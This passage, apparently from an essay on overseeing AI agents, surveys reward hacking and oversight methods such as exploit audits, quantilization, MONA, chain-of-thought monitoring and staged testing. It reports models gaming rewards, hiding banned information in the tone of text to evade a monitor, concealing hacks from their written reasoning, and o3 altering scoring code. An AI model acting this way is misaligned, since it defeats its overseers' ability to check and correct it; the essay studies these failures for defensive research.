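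Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which Tseng and colleagues note human players find easy to handle. But one adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition prevented KataGo from recapturing, and it won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions a move. Past exploits were therefore a good but incomplete guide to the next one, and knowing the kind of exploit did not make KataGo safe from it.

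### Searching one's own task for exploits

Designers now use the same approach on training tasks before anyone trains an agent on them. In a *hacker–fixer loop*, one language model, the hacker, tries to earn the reward without doing the task. The loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lets the hacker read the verifier's code but not change it. Another model judges whether a successful attempt was an exploit or an honest solution. If it was an exploit, a fixer repairs the task, and the hacker attacks the repaired version.

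*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found 323 exploitable tasks in this way. It also tested whether fixes based on a weaker model's attacks would stop stronger models. On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, fixes based on attacks by Gemini 3 Flash cut the attack success rate to zero, from 76 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39 to 17 per cent. A weaker model can evidently anticipate much of what a stronger one will exploit, but how much depends on the task.

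A search for exploits may find none because it was too weak, even when exploits exist. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to look for exploits in 49 programming tasks in which an agent has to fix a bug and pass a set of tests. An exploit was a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the known correct one. For example, one fix changed its behaviour only when either of two test functions had called it. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 tasks, or 22.4 per cent. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, an average of 57.8 per cent. Across the three runs, it found exploits in 35 tasks, so each run missed at least six tasks in which another run found an exploit.

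Some of these exploits may be harmless, since a bug can have more than one reasonable fix. For Sonnet 5.5, the wrong behaviour appeared on an input mentioned in the task description in 21.8 per cent of tasks. That figure is a safer estimate of how many tasks would reward a clearly bad solution. As Rajan points out, either rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

Developers who audit their tasks beforehand still find problems during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training teams of agents, reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks after training had begun. Some tasks leaked their answers, for instance through a stored code history that included the correct fix. The total also includes broken tasks, such as problems with no text, so it overstates the number of missed exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar process for a pair of language models. Its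 developers first screened tasks with hacking agents, then kept checking during training because the policy might discover shortcuts that the screening had missed. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout, but the developers also gave those attempts zero reward, so the low rate can't be attributed to the screening alone.

People can anticipate the general kinds of flaw in these tasks fairly well. Answers within the agent's reach, tests that check too little and scoring code that the agent can alter all appeared in older cases. Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three similar groups: those that give the right things the wrong weights, those that measure a different quantity from the one intended, and those that cover only part of the area that matters. An overseer can use such lists to decide where to search. The researchers who built the hide-and-seek game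 would not have predicted box surfing from them, though they might have thought to test the simulator's physics.

It is harder to anticipate what else an agent will learn when it learns an exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained a model to find flaws in a learned reward for computer code. The model also became more inclined to flatter users, although nobody had rewarded it for flattery. An overseer who had correctly predicted the coding exploit would have had little reason to check for this change.

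### Predicting when a known exploit will spread

Some of the most precise forecasts concern timing. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) planted two known loopholes in programming tasks. One let the model write its own test function, and the other showed it example tests whose answers it could copy into its program. They recorded 325 training runs and defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were exploits.

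Their simulator gives each problem a probability of a correct answer, an exploit and any other outcome. It learns from a few real runs how success on one problem shifts the probabilities on the others, then simulates a new run many times. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for eight new training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11.3 per cent. Using five real runs of each set-up as the forecast gave an error of 23.5 per cent.

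How often a model used the exploit before training was not enough to predict the onset. The number of attempts per problem also mattered. If an exploit appears in 0.5 per cent of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.995¹⁶ ≈ 8% with 16 attempts

1 − 0.995⁶⁴ ≈ 27% with 64 attempts

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the agent has sampled, so more attempts tend to make the onset earlier. Starting with easy problems also made it earlier, possibly because honest solutions were rare by the time training reached the hard problems.

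*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers a shorter warning during training. It probes the model directly at intervals for signs that it has learned to exploit the reward. The resulting score rises about 40 training steps before exploits become frequent.

Both methods require that someone has already identified the exploit, or at least has a way to recognise it. Deng and colleagues gave their simulator the category "exploit" and a detector for it. The simulator could not have predicted a third loophole, because any attempt that used one would have counted as something other than an exploit.

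Nobody appears to have published a study that scored people's predictions, made before training, of which exploits an agent would find. The claim that overseers cannot anticipate exploits therefore rests largely on anecdotes, and the compilers of the main collections asked for surprising ones. An exploit that somebody foresaw and removed usually goes unreported. We know that Tracey and colleagues worried about coil currents only because they mentioned it in a paper, and it is hard to say whether they prevented the problem or would never have encountered it.

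## What oversight can do without foresight, and what it costs in discovery

An overseer who cannot foresee an agent's solutions can still limit how far they depart from solutions people trust, learn enough to judge them, or try them first where mistakes do little harm. How much discovery is lost depends on the method and the task.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

The DeepMind team set a blunt limit when it removed some coils from the tokamak controller's options. A softer limit charges the agent for departing from a *reference policy*, often a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The agent then maximises

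expected reward − β × D

where β sets the price of departing. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(a) / π₀(a)] over the actions a that the agent's policy π chooses, and π₀ is the reference policy. For a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

π₀(a) × exp[r(a) / β]

where r(a) is the action's reward.

Suppose an agent is penalised for departing from human play, which gives AlphaGo's move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the move earns more reward than the alternatives, which are all equally good. If the advantage is 5β, where β is the weight of the penalty, the agent plays the move about 1.5 per cent of the time. If the advantage is 10β, it plays the move 69 per cent of the time. A large enough reward from either a discovery or a reward hack can overcome the penalty.

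KataGo's developer reports that AlphaGo's move 37 hardly changed either side's chances of winning, so a penalty would probably have kept AlphaGo from playing it. AlphaGo might well have won anyway, but Go players would have had one less reason to reconsider the fifth-line shoulder hit. A penalty can therefore prevent discoveries without lowering an agent's score much.

Some evidence supports keeping a policy close to a reference policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) recounts a finding by Gao and colleagues that as a policy optimises harder against a learned reward, its true performance rises to a peak and then falls. A penalty for moving away from the reference can hold the policy near the peak, but somebody has to guess where the peak is. Replacing the reference from time to time with a newer copy of the policy, as in ProRL, leaves room for further learning, but people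 have less reason to trust the newer copy.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a limit with a firm cap in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with an agent that has to make money on the stock market but whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, π₀, such as what careful traders would do. It ranks the actions by reward and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in their original proportions. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π₀, so if harm is never negative,

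expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under π₀

The overseer doesn't need to know what form the harm might take. If careful traders cause a crash once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 attempts.

The same cap applies to good actions. With human play as the trusted distribution and q = 0.01, the highest possible probability of move 37 is

0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01

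The program could play the move at most 1 per cent of the time, however good the move was. Playing it every time would require q = 0.0001, which would raise the bound on harm to 10,000 times the trusted level. A cleverer method can't avoid this trade-off, because if a policy makes some action more than 100 times as likely as before, and all the harm comes from that action, expected harm rises to more than 100 times its previous level.

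The guarantee is a theorem, so its usefulness depends on whether its assumptions hold. If one in 100 trusted solutions is a reward hack, and these hacks outscore every legitimate solution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose only hacks. The bound also covers only a single choice. An agent that quantilizes two successive moves separately can make a particular pair of moves 10,000 times as likely, and after ten moves the bound is useless. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this problem but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

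### Rewarding steps that an overseer understands

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a limit that depends on the overseer's understanding instead of past practice. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an apparently pointless step can become likely because it sets up a large reward much later. MONA trains each step only on

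r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the step's immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

The method targets *multi-step* reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that are jointly necessary but not sufficient individually. Farquhar and colleagues built a simple example, Camera Dropbox, in which an agent moves boxes around a small grid. It earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. If the honest route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, the totals are

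honest: 1 − 0.06 = 0.94

hack: 2 − 0.20 = 1.80

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the behaviour with the higher total reward. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns no credit for the second box, and the overseer has no reason to approve of it. In results Heath took from the project's released data, ordinary training ended with 91.5 per cent reward hacking and 7.7 per cent intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9 per cent intended behaviour.

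The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. Its measured reward was higher than that of the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

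In the other test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without nationality, because it hid the information in the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The MONA model did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

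Both methods had the same supervision in these tests, so MONA could prevent the hack without the overseer recognising it. But the ban on using outcomes was essential. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision a second, fixed model made after reading the summary. The first model again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the second model.

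### What MONA leaves out

MONA does not prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming test, a model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It could also gain approval by making a bad step look good, as the robot hand did when it only appeared to grasp an object. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. That would be hard for a tokamak controller, which sets its voltages ten thousand times a second, because an overseer could tell little from one setting and may be unable to follow a plan that runs through a full second of them.

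Approval also takes a lot of work, so designers will want to automate it. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two learned classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The reward was the difference between their predictions. The best version with calibrated classifiers never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. Heath attributes the low rate to insufficient training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat at it either.

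Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the move relied on foresight that surprised people. MONA mainly gives up solutions whose merit people can see only afterwards. It is less likely than quantilization to lose solutions that are unprecedented but easy to appreciate. A chemist who saw how a ring explained the data on benzene could have approved Kekulé's idea, even though a distribution of earlier proposals would have given it almost no probability.

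In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak and low-stakes to justify the loss. That advice should be reconsidered now that agents have broken into outside systems during tests. But the published experiments involve two-step tasks and a toy grid, so they don't show how well MONA would work on such agents.

### What Go players learned from superhuman programs

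A limit based on understanding becomes less costly as the overseer understands more. Go offers the best record of people catching up with solutions that once baffled them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the move KataGo preferred:

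decision quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 per cent, the player's decision scores 97.

Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. The researchers marked the first move in each game that departed from every earlier sequence in the records, and compared the quality of these moves with the rest. The table gives their estimates in points of decision quality, relative to unmarked moves before 2016 and adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

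| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

New moves improved nearly twice as much as other moves, but they had started out worse and were still about 0.1 points behind afterwards. The disadvantage of leaving known sequences became much smaller, but these figures don't show that leaving them made players better. Each game has only one new move, so most of the total improvement came from other moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

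They present better evidence that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, although by then 99 per cent of games no longer matched any recorded sequence. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The researchers then added 600,000 moves by a program to the records, as though it had played them just before 2016. If players had only been copying programs, many of their new moves would no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

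Other studies make the break in 2016 look less dramatic. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. This complexity began to rise in professional games after 2008, well before AlphaGo. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a high level. Players also made more errors as fights accumulated in the late middle game, so they took on harder positions without fully mastering them. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes that superhuman programs caused only a modest and short-lived disruption when compared with four centuries of recorded openings. Opening diversity had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling.

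Learning from the same programs may also make people think alike. In online chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that groups of players with more experience of AI feedback used a less diverse set of openings (correlation −0.59). The danger for oversight is that people who think alike will miss the same flaws. Professionals who trained with KataGo for years apparently missed its weakness to ring attacks, which a program found by trying to beat KataGo. Overseers may therefore learn little about an agent's bad solutions from studying its good ones.

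The Go players also had several years and an exact way to tell who had won, while an overseer who must decide this week whether to approve an unfamiliar solution has neither. Targeted teaching can be faster, as it was for the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts, but the researchers had already selected concepts that another program could learn.

### Explanations that people can check

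An agent might help its overseer by explaining its solution. Dharna and colleagues, citing Ma and others (2026), point out that game-playing models can now justify their moves in English. But such an explanation may be persuasive without being true, as when the question-answering models invented evidence. An explanation is useful for oversight only if it includes something the overseer can test.

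Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) write in *Domain-Level Explainability* that to trust a strategy they find counterintuitive, experts would need an explanation that projects what will happen next, compares this with what would happen under other choices, and gives the uncertainty of its predictions. If a Go program predicts that a move will weaken a group on the left, for example, a player can check this by exploring the likely replies. The more common approach is to build a simpler model that imitates the agent, but Andrulis and colleagues doubt that such a model could capture a superhuman strategy.

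In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. A small model learned to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and a larger model wrote the solutions in two roles. The larger model was rewarded when the small model accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

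That result supports training for clarity, but it also shows that the same process can produce better deception. The method needs problems with known answers so that trainers can tell which role the model has fulfilled. Nobody would have those answers for a new kind of plasma controller. Requiring a checkable explanation also hinders discovery, since a good solution with no short explanation would be at a disadvantage.

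### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so overseers can read it without asking for an explanation. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that a language model can detect reward hacking far better when it reads another model's reasoning than when it sees only that model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor a stronger reasoning model this way. The paper also reports that adding the monitor's verdict to the reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents, if the optimisation is light.

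A training run at Google shows the risk of doing this. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes how it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

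| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

Counting the suspicious terms would have suggested that the problem was shrinking, while features of the solutions suggested that it was growing. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty seems to have caused the drop in mentions in the first run. Google gives the first run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

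Removing the penalty does not guarantee openness. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's effect and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and instead hid it in the tone of the text. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. Written reasoning can reveal a hack, but reasoning that doesn't mention one is poor evidence that none took place.

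Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. They imagine an agent that has to earn money and discovers that it can send out malicious software. A simple scanner would catch the software the first time. But if the scanner's result feeds into the reward, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. An overseer should therefore keep some checks out of training, even though the agent will learn nothing from them.

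### Testing in stages

An overseer who doesn't understand a solution can still judge its consequences, starting where failure does little harm. They might test a new controller in a simulator, then in a short trial, then in wider use under observation, correcting the task after each surprise. The tokamak project worked roughly like this. Nobody had predicted the strain, but the physicists caught it before anything broke.

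A simulator can hide a problem by leaving out part of the real world, as the first stage did with the strain. It can also introduce new problems, like the flaw that let an agent stop monsters from shooting in an imitation of Doom. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that a simulator also protects in one way, because an agent that trains only in a simulator gets no reward for exploiting things the simulator leaves out.

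Limited trials on the real system reveal common failures much better than rare ones. If a solution causes visible harm in 0.5 per cent of runs, then the chance of seeing this at least once in 300 runs is

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

Even if none of the 300 runs causes harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That might be acceptable in a warehouse robot that occasionally drops a box, but not in a controller that could wreck a fusion experiment. The calculation also assumes that each run carries the same risk. Wear that breaks a part after 10,000 runs would cause no failure in the first 300.

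Staged testing takes time and can reject good solutions as well as bad ones. Andrulis and colleagues note that in complex strategic problems, a decisive action may look disadvantageous long before its benefits appear. A short trial would count against such a strategy. They add that a representative real-world test is often impossible, for example because competitors will respond differently once they have seen the strategy.

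Fixing one failure does not always prevent the next. When Krcah changed how his simulated creatures were scored, they went from standing tall to toppling over, and KataGo still lost to new attacks after nine rounds of defence. Repeated repair is a reasonable way to improve a game-playing program, because each failure only loses a game, but a bad way to manage a task where the first failure could kill someone or destroy the only machine.

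Repairing errors after they appear also fails when nobody can see the error. If a reward hack looks like success in the simulator, in the trial and in use, people have no reason to fix it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They expected this to change as agents became more capable, particularly if agents could copy themselves or prevent people from correcting them. In such cases, an overseer would have to accept tighter limits before the first trial.

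### Creativity and control

The conflict is sharpest in *open-ended* systems, which keep producing new solutions without a fixed goal. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) develops a 2020 argument by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman that such a system, without explicit guidance, can reach solutions no designer could have specified but is also hard to steer away from harmful ones. Safety tests may also go out of date as the system changes.

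Sheth and colleagues define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict the system's output. Let L(s, t) be the expected error when an observer who has seen everything up to time s predicts the solution produced at time t. The system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable:

novel: after any time t, there is a later time u with L(s, u) > L(s, t)

learnable: L(t, u) < L(s, u) whenever s < t < u

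Solutions become harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, but an observer who keeps studying the output gets better at predicting them. Sheth and colleagues conclude from the first case that people can't reliably anticipate whether future solutions will be safe.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone. A program that produced ever stranger cap sets could satisfy both conditions even though all its solutions would be harmless lists of points. Predicting a solution is different from predicting whether it is safe. The argument is much stronger for a system that can produce many kinds of things. Sheth and colleagues imagine one that makes scientific discoveries, which might include the recipe for a dangerous virus.

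The second condition offers some hope, because overseers can do better if they keep learning, though learning takes time. Sheth and colleagues argue that safety, speed and novelty cannot all be high at once, so designers have to choose which to limit. They suggest slower exploration for drug discovery, less novelty for autonomous vehicles and looser safety requirements for games and art.

*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, takes a stricter position. It argues that existing safety frameworks alone are unlikely to deal with the loss of predictability and control in open-ended agents, and that researchers must address these risks before large-scale deployment. The argument is persuasive for agents that act in the world, because their first mistake may be irreversible. But applying it to every open-ended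 search would give up discoveries for little gain in safety.

Overseers don't need to restrict a search when a verifier checks everything that matters about a solution and the agent can't tamper with the verifier. FunSearch quickly wrote many strange programs, and its checker rejected any set of points that broke the rules. Limiting it to programs that mathematicians might have written would not have made the results more correct. But agents sometimes do tamper, as OpenAI's o3 did when it altered the scoring code on some of METR's tasks. A verifier can also leave out something that matters. For example, a test that checks only whether a virus spreads would approve dangerous designs.

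A better verifier can also recover some of the solutions that a limit rules out. If the tokamak simulator's module for coil forces had measured the strain accurately, the DeepMind team could have kept the coils in use, rejected any run that put too much force on the machine, and let the agent search for a safer way to use them.
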